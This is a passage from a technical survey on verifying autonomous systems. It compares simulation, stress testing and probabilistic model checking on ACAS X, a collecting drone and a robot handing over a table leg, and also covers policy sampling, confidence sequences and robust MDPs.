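In Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, only one of the two aircraft carries ACAS X. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the actual ACAS X software using adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for likely failures. Every aircraft in their simulations carried ACAS X, and the simulated pilots obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three.

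The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while ordinary simulation with the same computing time found none. The search chose how the pilots flew when they weren't following an advisory, so the 18% isn't a failure rate. Several near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb. The instruction had made sense a few seconds earlier, but the pilot now began the climb from below the intruder.

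With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some resulted from how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Model checking couldn't have found it in a model with only two aircraft.

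Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed, searching 2,700 starting situations for each system. They found encounters where only ACAS X failed in 10 situations, and encounters where only TCAS failed in 22. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS did better because it warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to wait longer, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

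### How ACAS X won acceptance

The safety case for ACAS X relied heavily on simulation. Katz and colleagues describe the encounter models used in the simulations, which researchers fitted to nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating encounters and adjusting the logic. Lee and colleagues report one set of 75 million simulated encounters in which the near-collision rate was 3.63 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.36 with TCAS, a reduction of 17%. In other sets the reduction was about 20% and 54%. ACAS X also roughly halved the number of alerts.

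The team used flight tests to check and correct the simulator, learn what pilots thought of the alerts, and find performance problems. They flew 279 scripted encounters during development, far too few to measure a risk of a few in 10,000. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which revealed that its traffic warnings and tracking software needed changes. RTCA, the American organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

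Von Essen and Giannakopoulou expected their results to feed into certification as well. Other researchers tried to prove that no near-collision can happen under stated limits. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer let the intruder manoeuvre freely up to a maximum acceleration. They used a theorem prover to find conditions under which the pilot can always avoid it. They didn't check the advisory table directly, because its 29 million regions between grid points lead to at least half a trillion cases. An engineer can instead test whether a given advisory meets the proven conditions. The proofs cover real-valued heights and speeds, so they have no discretisation error, but they don't give the probability of a near-collision when the conditions fail.

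### A drone that collects objects

In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues used simulation to build the model they checked. Their drone follows fixed decision rules as it searches a small indoor arena for objects, picks them up and takes them to a drop-off point. It may drop an object, run low on battery or have to make an emergency landing.

A model of every rotor movement would have far too many states, so the researchers treated activities such as "approach the object" as single actions. They built a small simulation of each activity to find out how long it takes and how likely each outcome is, then put those numbers into a PRISM model.

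PRISM's clock in this model counts whole units of time. If an action takes 4.3 seconds, say, the model allows it to take either 4 or 5 and gives no probability for the choice. PRISM then computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all these choices. For a mission with three objects and a 900-second limit, the results were:

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
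| Mission succeeds | 0.679 | 0.761 |
| Drone searches the arena but misses some objects | 0.181 | 0.262 |
| Emergency landing | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The model had 116 million states. PRISM took about 8 minutes to build it and 5 to 14 minutes to check each property. Simulating 10,000 complete missions took more than two weeks.

That comparison somewhat overstates the speed advantage of model checking. The 10,000 runs would estimate the success probability to within about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the range from PRISM is 8.2 points wide. About 460 runs would give an interval as wide as PRISM's and take around 15 hours at two minutes per run. The same runs would also estimate all the other properties. Model checking is still much faster here, but by a factor of about 40 to 70 for one property instead of several hundred or more. The PRISM times also exclude the work of building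 the small simulations.

The range from 0.679 to 0.761 accounts only for error from rounding times. If a small simulation gave the wrong probability of dropping an object, the true success rate could lie outside that range. In *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) simulated the complete mission in detail and report that the results agree with PRISM's bounds. This is good evidence that simplifying the drone's behaviour introduced little error, but weaker evidence about the physical drone, because a mistaken assumption about the motors or camera could affect both models.

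Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues also used the model to improve the drone. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, they used PRISM to compute when the drone should recharge. The original rule was to recharge when the battery fell below a threshold. The best policy was to recharge when the drone was near its base, which cut the expected mission time by roughly 40% to 60% in six test layouts. The true benefit may be smaller, because each calculation fixed the objects' positions in advance, so the policy could use information that a searching drone wouldn't have.

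To do this, Giaquinta and colleagues had to remove the open choices about how long actions take. Otherwise, when minimising mission time, PRISM would have selected favourable durations as well as good times to recharge. A stochastic game could leave recharging to the drone and durations to its surroundings, but the available tools couldn't handle models of this size.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

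Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) added physical experiments to the comparison in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Their robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and uses three sensors to check whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It lets go if all three readings are positive. The researchers set two possible requirements, that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory or at least 60% in a research laboratory.

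The methods disagreed at first:

| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Experiments with ten volunteers | 88% (88 of 100) | Not repeated |

In the original PRISM model, the robot could not drop the leg, because nobody had considered that possibility when writing the model. In the simulation, which included a physics engine, the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand. But the simulated robot dropped the leg far too often, in about 20% of handovers, compared with 2% in the experiments with volunteers.

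The simulation's 80% was closer to the experimental result than it would otherwise have been, because two errors partly cancelled. It had too many grip failures, but it didn't reproduce the sensor failures that caused ten of the 12 failed handovers in the experiments. The robot failed to detect the person's pull in seven of these ten and misjudged where the person's hand was in the other three. The researchers gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and motor limits, added tracking errors, and let the simulated person pull more gently.

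To correct the PRISM model, Webster and colleagues first replaced their guesses about the sensors with the measured failure rates, but the success rate stayed at almost 100%. The model let the robot reread each sensor until the reading was positive, so a single failure had little effect. The measured 7.1% failure rate for the pressure sensor, however, was per handover, not per reading. When they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding grip failures reduced it to 88.2%.

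The last correction to the PRISM model came from the simulation. In one of 500 runs, the robot's control software crashed because it couldn't connect to its motion planner in time. This hadn't happened in 100 experiments, and the heavy load that the simulation put on the computer may have been the only cause. The researchers added the crash to the model as a precaution, and the model then gave 88.0%.

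The final agreement is less impressive than it looks because both methods relied on the experiments they were meant to match. The PRISM result is now the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three come from those experiments. The researchers also tuned the simulator to the same experiments. With only 100 handovers, the experiments are consistent with a true success rate of about 80% to 94% if the attempts were independent. They may not have been, since one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures. The evidence still supports the conclusion that the robot meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one. The initial disagreements were arguably more useful than the final agreement, because each one helped the researchers find a specific mistake.

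The results still differed for some other requirements. One required the robot to hand over the object if the person was ready. The robot met this requirement in 90% of the experiments and in every simulated run that tested it. The results differed because observers judged whether the person was ready in the experiments, while the simulator's automatic check relied on the robot's sensors. A sensor error therefore counted as a failure in the laboratory but not in the simulator. Another requirement limited the robot's speed at the start. The robot exceeded the limit in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulated runs, but the PRISM model didn't include speed, so model checking couldn't detect this.

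### How the cost of each method grows

In 2006, Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared the running times of the two methods on the same Markov chains. One represented a pair of queues and another a server that visits several stations in turn. The question was always whether the probability of some event within a time limit was above or below a threshold. For model checking, the running time is roughly proportional to

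number of steps × number of transitions in the model

and for simulation to

number of steps × number of runs.

Both methods therefore take longer when the time limit is longer, but extra transitions directly slow only model checking.

Memory was a stricter limit than time. In the 2006 tests, the researchers used a 500 MHz computer and allowed each program 700 megabytes, which was enough to model-check about 27 million states. Ten years later, Hoffmann and colleagues checked more than four times as many on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Simulation never ran out of memory in the 2006 tests, but it can if the system itself is large. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou couldn't simulate their most detailed versions of ACAS X because the advisory tables didn't fit in memory.

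Greater accuracy can slow simulation much more than model checking. Model checking can produce extra decimal places with little more computation, though these won't correct a discretisation error. Younes and colleagues used Wald's sequential test for simulation, and it took about a hundred times longer when they made its indifference region a hundred times narrower. Reducing the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.01% only about doubled the time.

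Simulation could compete with model checking even on a small model. With ten stations, it took as long as model checking only when the researchers narrowed the indifference region to within about 0.00007 of the threshold. Many computers can also share the simulation runs, and simulation still works when waiting times follow distributions that make the numerical calculation much harder. Model checking did better on the pair of queues when the time limit was long, because the probabilities eventually stopped changing and the program could finish early, while each simulated run had to continue.

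Younes and colleagues also combined the two methods for questions that contain one probability inside another, like the one about missing advisories in ACAS X. Their program computes the inner probability for every state by model checking, then estimates the outer one by simulation. They tested it on a robot that must cross a grid while keeping a good chance of contacting its base, with a janitor moving around in its way. On the larger grids, the combination was faster than model checking alone.

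## What can simulation say about choices that have no known probability?

Younes and colleagues compared running times on Markov chains, which leave no choices open. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013) point out in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that when a model does contain open choices, simulation can't begin until something settles them. The simulator will settle any choices that the engineer hasn't.

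### A coin toss that nobody specified

Suppose an engineer loads the delivery robot's MDP into a simulator without fixing a policy. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that many statistical model checking tools implicitly choose among the available actions with equal probability. Each attempt then crashes with probability 0.0125 and returns to the start with probability 0.2375, so the crash probability for the whole delivery is 0.0125/0.7625, or 1.64%. The robot appears to meet its 2% limit, although its worst-case crash probability is 2.17%.

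More runs don't help, because they still simulate a robot that tosses a fair coin before every attempt, and the real robot doesn't choose that way. A million runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.61% to 1.66%, which is correct for the simulated robot but doesn't show that the real one is safe enough. A robot that learns to prefer the quicker route will take the corridor more and more often, and it breaks the limit once it does so on 82% of attempts or more.

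The error can be much larger when an opponent makes the choices. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a virus spreading through a computer network. A model in which the virus picks its next target at random leaves out the possibility that it picks targets that help it get past the network's defences. If it does, some computers that look moderately safe under the random model might be almost certain to catch the virus.

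A simulator can also accept only models whose open choices can't affect the result. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, describe one called FIG, for systems whose parts fail and get repaired at random times. It requires models to be written in a form that guarantees this property. For other models, they use model checking. Their program draws a range for each random time, leaves the exact time within the range open, and computes an upper bound on the highest probability and a lower bound on the lowest.

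### Sampling policies

Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez proposed picking many policies at random, simulating each one separately, and keeping the one with the worst result.

Policies are difficult to store because a list of choices for every state can take as much memory as the model. One solution is to represent each policy by a single number. At every open choice, the program combines this number with the current state and passes the result through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. This output determines the action. Policy 7 therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and its choices are unrelated to those of policy 8. If the program uses the whole history instead of the current state, a policy's choices can depend on what happened earlier. A 32-bit number can identify about 4.3 billion policies.

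If the delivery robot's policies depend only on its current state, there are only two, "always corridor" and "always yard". Ten random picks would miss the more dangerous one about once in a thousand tries. But if the worst case requires the dangerous option at each of 20 junctions, only about one policy in a million produces it. The program would have to sample about three million policies for a 95% chance of including that one.

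A policy nearly as bad as the worst one is often enough. The amount of sampling needed to find one depends on how common such policies are, rather than on the number of states. The 2014 paper found that they weren't rare in most of its case studies.

### The worst of many estimates

Picking the highest of many estimates tends to overstate the worst crash probability. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a crash probability of exactly 1.5%, and the program simulates each one 1,000 times. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.8% by chance alone, so the program would report a violation of the 2% limit although every policy meets it. Legay and colleagues note that as the number of policies grows, the highest estimate tends towards 100%, whatever the true probabilities are.

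One solution is to make every estimate more reliable. For M policies, a largest error of e and a total chance of error of d, the number of runs per policy is

N = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − d)^(1/M))) / (2e²)

With one policy, this formula reduces to Okamoto's, which gives 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 policies, each needs about 52,900 runs, and with a million, each needs about 87,400. The number of runs per policy grows slowly, but the total for 1,000 policies is already about 53 million.

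The other solution is to use the first runs only to select a policy, then estimate its crash probability from new runs. The new runs did not influence the selection, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid.

Smart sampling, the method in the 2014 paper, uses fewer runs on policies that are clearly not the worst. Given 100,000 runs per round, it starts with 317 policies and runs each 317 times. If the worst of them crashes in 4% of its runs, the method draws 4,000 new policies and runs each 25 times, enough to expect one crash from a policy that bad. It discards the policies that never crashed. In each later round, it drops the safer half of the remaining policies and divides the 100,000 runs among the rest.

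For a wireless network protocol, this method took 1.2 million runs per result, compared with 270 million when every policy got the same number of runs. It also worked on a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, far too many for model checking. The estimated minimum probabilities for that model were 0.496 and 0.745. The true values, inferred from smaller versions of the model, were 0.5 and 0.75. On a self-stabilising algorithm, however, the estimates missed the true values by more than the stated margin of error.

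### A bound on one side only

The method's guarantee covers only the policies it sampled, so that miss doesn't contradict it. If new runs put one policy's crash probability between 2.1% and 2.3%, the robot fails its requirement, with the stated confidence, because that policy breaks the limit. But if none of 10,000 sampled policies breaks the limit, an unsampled policy still might. Sampling therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case crash probability but no upper bound.

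D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues argue that a method that samples policies without looking inside the model cannot avoid this limitation. To get an upper bound, the engineer would need to know how likely the program is to sample one of the worst policies, and finding that out essentially means solving the original problem.

This matters little if the designers control the robot's route, since they can install the best policy they find and rely on its measured crash probability. If the route depends on other people or on what the robot will learn, a lower bound on the worst-case crash probability can show that the robot is unsafe but not that it is safe.

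### Trading one objective against another

D'Argenio and colleagues applied policy sampling to designs with several objectives. For the delivery robot, "always yard" is safer but "always corridor" needs fewer attempts. The Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on another.

Their program simulates each sampled policy, computes a confidence interval for every objective, and takes the pessimistic end of each interval. Designers can mix policies by choosing one at random before each delivery, so every compromise between these pessimistic results is also achievable, with the stated confidence. Better compromises may exist among the policies the program didn't sample.

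The researchers compared their method with exact model checking on 40 benchmark problems. The table gives the range over all versions of the method. The last column gives the factor by which the results must be scaled to cover the true front, so 1 means they already cover it.

| Model | States | Model checking | Policy sampling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | 532,000 | 3.8 minutes | 2.4 to 22 seconds | 1.35 to 1.71 |
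| Submarine, larger version | 26.1 million | Over an hour (stopped) | 2.5 to 28 seconds | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Person carrying bottles | 36,000 | 21 seconds | 7.3 to 15 seconds | 10.1 to 32.0 |
| Bottles, larger version | 40.6 million | Over an hour (stopped) | 9.8 to 28 seconds | 43.5 to 117 |

Sampling can fail when good policies are rare, as in the bottle example. A person who carries more than one bottle has a 10% chance of dropping one with each movement, so one of the best policies is to carry a single bottle every time. A random policy is very unlikely to make that choice in every state, and each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000 policies. Trying more policies with fewer runs each usually helped, but the results for the bottles were still poor.

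### Learning a bad policy, then measuring it

A program can also use reinforcement learning to search for a bad policy. It controls only the open choices, such as the route, and receives a reward whenever the robot crashes. The engineer then fixes the learned policy and estimates its crash probability from new runs. Adaptive stress testing doesn't produce a failure rate, because there the program also picks the disturbances.

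Learning can find a policy that random sampling would almost never pick, because it can improve one choice at a time. The measured crash probability is valid for the learned policy but, as with random sampling, is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a worse policy may exist.

D'Argenio and colleagues criticised a 2012 method of this kind by Henriques, Martins and colleagues. The method learns by counting how often each choice appears in runs that satisfy the property, which doesn't reliably lead to the best policy. It also tests one learned policy after another until one passes. Each test has a small chance of giving a wrong answer, so repeated testing will eventually produce a false success.

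Uppaal Stratego combines model checking with learning to help designers find a good policy. It first uses model checking to find the choices compatible with strict requirements. It then learns which of those choices work best, for example which have the lowest cost, and measures the resulting policy by simulation.

### Estimating every transition

To get an upper bound on the worst case, the program can estimate the model instead of individual policies. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual approach as a loop with three steps:

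1. Sample: simulate the system and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Infer: compute a confidence interval for every transition probability, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Solve: compute a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability over all policies. If they are too far apart, go back to step 1.

The delivery robot has six probabilities to estimate, three for each route. For 95% confidence overall, each interval can have a 0.83% chance of error. If the program tries each route 10,000 times and the observed shares match the true probabilities, the worst-case crash probability is between about 1.8% and 2.6%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the robot meets its limit. With 100,000 attempts at each route, the range narrows to about 2.04% to 2.31%, and the robot fails to meet its limit.

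These bounds cover every policy, including those that nobody simulated, because a policy can only combine actions whose outcomes the program has already estimated. But the program has to store the whole model, so state explosion is a problem again. It also needs access to the system's current state and enough data from every part of the model that could affect the answer.

### When to stop collecting data

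In that example, the engineer checked the result after 10,000 attempts, found it inconclusive, and collected more data. Repeated checking breaks the guarantee because each check has its own 5% chance of error. If an engineer recomputes a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of data, there is about a 19% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the checks never end, the common kinds of interval can be certain to miss it at some point.

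An interval that misses the true probability does no harm if the program keeps sampling, but the stopping rule may make the program more likely to stop when the interval is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues construct an example in which a system, such as a robot, must complete two steps. The first succeeds with probability 0.3. The second always succeeds, but the program has hardly sampled it, so its interval still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for the whole task therefore runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the interval for the first step. If the program stops when the width falls below 0.3, it stops only when U is below 0.3, and the interval then excludes the true probability of 0.3. U is certain to fall below 0.3 at some point if the program keeps sampling the first step.

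Most earlier methods reuse the full chance of error in this way, so their proofs of correctness are invalid, though their published results may still be correct. The example depends on an unlucky sampling pattern and an unlucky choice of width. Kueffner and colleagues couldn't find a case where the existing programs based on Okamoto's formula reliably fail, because that formula is so conservative. The exact binomial interval is less conservative, and they cite an earlier analysis showing that it falls short of its stated confidence under some stopping rules.

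### Intervals that stay valid

A simple fix is to divide the 5% among the checks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger did this in 2019, although Kueffner and colleagues found that a bug in the 2019 code kept it from dividing the 5% properly. The method is wasteful because it treats each check as a separate experiment, although most of the data is the same as last time. If the checks are evenly spaced, halving the share each time even prevents the confidence intervals from shrinking to zero width.

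A confidence sequence avoids this waste. It gives an interval after every observation, and there is a 95% chance that all of these intervals, however many there are, contain the true value. The engineer can therefore look at the data at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the corridor's crash probability. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against their value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. After each crash, the program multiplies the gambler's money by the crash probability estimated from the earlier attempts, divided by the gambler's value. After each attempt without a crash, it does the same with the probabilities of not crashing. This is the ratio from Wald's test, with the estimate replacing the fixed alternative.

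If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The program discards each value whose gambler reaches $20, and the values that remain form the interval. If the true probability is 2% and the estimates are good, the program needs roughly 800 attempts to discard the incorrect value of 1%.

Kueffner and colleagues divide the 5% among the actions in each state and run a separate confidence sequence for each one. Their program can then update its bounds as the data arrives and concentrate on the actions that currently look most important. Their most efficient version applies the betting test to the average value of the next state, which is the quantity value iteration uses, and doesn't estimate the transition probabilities.

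### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues report that their approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, by which they mean the 2019 method. They compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models. The score is the number of samples a method needed divided by the number that the best method for that model needed, averaged over the models:

| Method | Score |
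|---|---|
| New approach, betting test on the average value | 1.3 |
| New approach, betting tests on single probabilities | 1.5 |
| Three-step loop, best version | 5.9 |
| Three-step loop, Okamoto-style intervals and halved allowances | 22 |
| 2019 method | 50 |

The figure of 50 comes from comparing the 2019 method with whichever method was best on each model. The best single method needs about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method. Much of this reduction comes from better intervals and a better division of the 5%, which also improve the old loop. The new approach needs about 4.5 times fewer samples than the best version of that loop, which is still a large reduction if each sample comes from a slow simulator or a physical robot.

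The largest of these models had about 345,000 states. When the probabilities are known, that is small for a model checker, so the method is most useful for models whose probabilities are unknown.

### What no amount of data can settle

The new approach assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are unknown. Kueffner and colleagues explain that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the requirement has no time limit.

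Suppose a robot patrols a warehouse indefinitely and has completed 10 million laps without a crash. If every lap carries the same risk, the zero-failure rule shows with 95% confidence that this risk is below 3 in 10 million. The probability of a crash in the next 1,000 laps is therefore below 0.03%. But because the robot never stops, the probability that it ever crashes is 1 if the risk is even one in a billion per lap, and 0 only if a crash is impossible. No finite number of crash-free laps can distinguish between these cases.

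Two kinds of knowledge resolve this. The engineer may know from the design whether a transition to a crash exists, or may know a lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists. If that limit is 0.001 per lap, about 3,000 laps without a crash are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that no transition to a crash exists. Which kind of knowledge the engineer is more likely to have depends on the system. For example, an engineer may be able to list the ways a part can fail without knowing how rarely each one happens.

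The program also needs a full list of the actions available in each state it has sampled, because a single untried action could completely change the answer. The result therefore stops holding if an adaptive robot learns a new action, as it does with model checking. It also stops holding if the probabilities change, a case Kueffner and colleagues leave to future work.

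## What if the probabilities in the model are wrong?

For the delivery robot, model checking found a worst-case crash probability of exactly 1/46, or about 2.17%. The calculation is exact, but it relies on an estimated crash probability of 0.02 for each attempt at the corridor.

Suppose the estimate comes from a log of 1,000 attempts, 20 of which ended in a crash. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval is 0.0123 to 0.0307. If we hold the probability of returning to the start at 0.08, the worst-case crash probability lies between 0.0123/0.92 and 0.0307/0.92, or about 1.3% and 3.3%. The 2% limit falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the log whether the robot meets its requirement.

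An engineer who puts only the observed share of crashes into the model won't notice this. Even if the true probability is 0.02, about 38% of logs of this length contain 18 crashes or fewer, and the model checker then calculates a worst case below 2%. If the share of crashes stayed at 2%, the engineer would need about 30,000 attempts before the whole interval lay above the limit.

### Ranges in place of numbers

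An interval MDP has a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within those ranges and add up to 1 for each action. If the same log contains 900 arrivals and 80 returns, the rounded ranges for the corridor are:

| Outcome | Observed share | Range | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.88 |
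| Ends up back at the start | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.0893 |
| Crashes | 0.02 | 0.0123 to 0.0307 | 0.0307 |

Robust value iteration computes the worst case over all these MDPs. It adds an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, who picks the probabilities after the robot has picked an action:

x(s) = max over actions a of [ max over allowed distributions p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′) ]

The inner maximum is easy to find. Every outcome starts at its lower bound. In the corridor, these bounds add up to 0.9523, and the remaining 0.0477 goes to the most dangerous outcomes first. The crash gets 0.0184, which brings it to its upper bound. The other 0.0293 goes to the return, which can't reach its upper bound because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the yard's probabilities are exact, the successive values of x are 0.0307, 0.0334 and 0.0337, and the worst case is about 3.4%.

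Each range is a separate 95% interval, so an engineer who wants 95% confidence in the final result has to widen them all. A model with thousands of estimated probabilities needs much wider ranges or much more data.

The analysis can also assume the probabilities most favourable to the robot instead of the least favourable. Volk and colleagues computed both cases for their board game. With a fair die, the best policy wins 63.1% of the time. They let the probability of each face lie anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, instead of exactly 6/36. The best policy wins 79.6% of the time with the most favourable probabilities in that range and 43.2% with the least favourable. They found that this small change to the die mattered much more than the player's strategy.

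They also note that, for the probability of eventually reaching a state, it makes no difference whether the probabilities are fixed once or can change at every step. The 3.4% bound therefore also covers a corridor whose danger varies from day to day, as long as the danger stays within its range, which a log from one quiet month can't guarantee.

### When the unknowns are linked

Robust value iteration assumes the worst probabilities for each action separately, so it can combine dangers that never occur together. Suppose a robot must cross a corridor and then a lobby. An unknown fraction q of visitors use the corridor and the rest the lobby. The crash probability is 0.02q in the corridor and 0.02(1 − q) in the lobby, so the total is never more than 2%. But if the engineer gives each place its own range from 0 to 0.02, robust value iteration uses 0.02 for both, as if every visitor were in both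 places at once. The worst case becomes 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

Researchers call ranges rectangular when the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in other states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, one with no links between actions and one with links only between actions in the same state. Allowing more links makes the result less pessimistic but harder to compute. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets of linked probabilities, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

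One compromise is to divide the unknown's range into small cells and compute a separate bound for each. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses bounds of this kind. In the example, ten equal cells for q lower the worst case from 3.96% to 2.2%, and a hundred lower it to 2.02%. But the number of cells multiplies with each unknown, so six unknowns with ten cells each need a million calculations.

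Links can also make better use of data. If the same floor polish makes two corridors slippery, a log from one provides information about the other. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) keeps only the values of the shared unknowns that fit all the learned ranges at once. The exact worst case over those values is still hard to compute, so it then loosens some of the links, which makes the bound less tight but faster to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a long introduction to the subject, covers a simpler way to limit nature, the "lightning does not strike twice" set, in which only a limited number of states can deviate from their expected probabilities.

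Treating the ranges as independent sometimes doesn't change the worst case. If slippery floors make both the corridor and the lobby more dangerous, the worst case is the slipperiest floor in both places, whether or not the model links the two.

### A formula in place of a number

Parametric model checking leaves the uncertain probabilities as letters and returns a formula. If c is the corridor's crash probability and r is its return probability, a robot that always takes the corridor crashes with probability

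c / (1 − r)

By this formula, the robot meets its limit when c is at most 0.02(1 − r), which is 0.0184 when r is 0.08. Raising c by one percentage point raises the robot's crash probability by 1.09 points, while raising r by one point raises it by only about 0.02 points. The engineer should therefore worry much more about the crash count than about the returns.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (Alasmari, 2021) uses such formulas to find the highest confidence level at which the data show whether a requirement is met. For the delivery robot, 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts give only about 23% confidence that it breaks the 2% limit, if r is exactly 0.08. This is more useful than "undecided" because it shows how far the data are from settling the question.

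VERACITY, a separate method in Alasmari's thesis, selects which data to collect next. It tests the system's components in rounds, choosing the tests before each round based on how strongly each component's estimate affects the result and how much testing that component costs.

For example, suppose the robot crashes in the corridor only when its camera misses a person (10% of attempts) and that person then fails to step aside (20% of those cases). After 1,000 tests of each, the typical error in the camera's estimate shifts the crash probability by 0.19 percentage points, and the typical error in the estimate for people shifts it by 0.13 points. Testing the camera on recorded images is also cheaper than staging encounters with volunteers, so the engineer should test the camera next. After 100,000 images, the camera's error shifts the crash probability by only 0.02 points. More images would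 then improve the estimate very little, and the engineer should pay for tests with volunteers instead.

The formulas can become very large. Volk and colleagues found this even for a simplified version of their board game, whose model had only 90 states. Storm can avoid writing the formula out by checking whether every combination of values in a region meets the requirement, or by dividing all the possible values into regions that meet it and regions that don't.

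### Decisions based on a wrong forecast

In *Effectiveness of pre-computed knowledge in self-adaptation*, Korn, Chrszon and colleagues tested what happens when a system acts on model-checking results whose assumptions are wrong. Their system, studied at TU Dresden, is a database server that can change how many processors it uses and how fast they run. Each day has ten time steps, and new tasks arrive in each step and wait in a buffer that holds 12. The day is a success if the server finishes every task without the buffer overflowing.

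The researchers used PRISM in advance to compute the success probability and energy use of each possible setting, and stored the results in a database. While the server runs, a program looks up its current state in the database and picks a setting. One rule puts success first and saving energy second. Another selects the smallest energy budget that gives a success probability above 99%. They compared these rules with a common rule of thumb, which always picks the setting that uses the least energy among those that can process new tasks immediately.

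When the workload forecast was right, the first rule never failed and used 11.8% less energy than the rule of thumb, on average over 100 random workload patterns. The second used 18.5% less and almost never failed. Both saved energy by postponing tasks when the forecast showed it was safe.

Korn and colleagues then made the actual workload heavier than forecast in these and ten other patterns. They raised the average load in every time step by a third of the server's capacity per step. The average success probability fell to 0.94 for the first rule and 0.92 for the second, with a worst case of 0.79 for the second. Both still used less energy than the rule of thumb. When the increase reached half of the server's capacity, neither rule could handle the load.

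The server's decisions were fairly robust, probably because the program checks how full the buffer is before each decision and can respond to unexpected work. The guarantee was much less robust, because the first rule was supposed to succeed every time but failed on about 6% of days with the heavier load. An engineer can reasonably use a rough model to choose good actions, but needs better evidence to rely on the probability computed from it. The experiment tested only one kind of error, in a simulated server that otherwise matched its model.

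### Uncertainties that a simulator leaves out

Putting ranges around a model's probabilities doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Many models assume that a part is equally likely to fail each day, however old it is. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that failure times usually follow other distributions, in which the risk can rise as the part wears out. If an engineer estimates a constant failure rate from new parts, even a wide range may exclude the rate for old ones.

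Simulators have the same problem. If the disturbance model is wrong, or the simulated wheels grip the floor better than real ones, the error affects every run, however many there are.

Stroeve, Blom and colleagues examined this question for TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (2020). They write that validation studies varied the encounters between aircraft but took limited account of variation within an encounter, such as in sensor noise and pilots' reactions. They built a simulator that runs industry versions of both systems and lets the user switch each source of uncertainty on or off.

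In one encounter, two aircraft fly level at the same height on crossing paths and would collide without an advisory. The researchers simulated it once without uncertainty, then 10,000 times for each combination of uncertainties:

| Uncertainties included | TCAS: average vertical miss | TCAS: near-collisions | ACAS X: average vertical miss | ACAS X: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 ft | 0% | 1,200 ft | 0% |
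| Sensor errors | 783 ft | 0% | 1,061 ft | 0% |
| Sensor errors and varying pilot reactions | 867 ft | 0% | 1,146 ft | 0% |
| The same, with pilots following only 80% of advisories | 963 ft | 0.58% | 1,054 ft | 1.14% |

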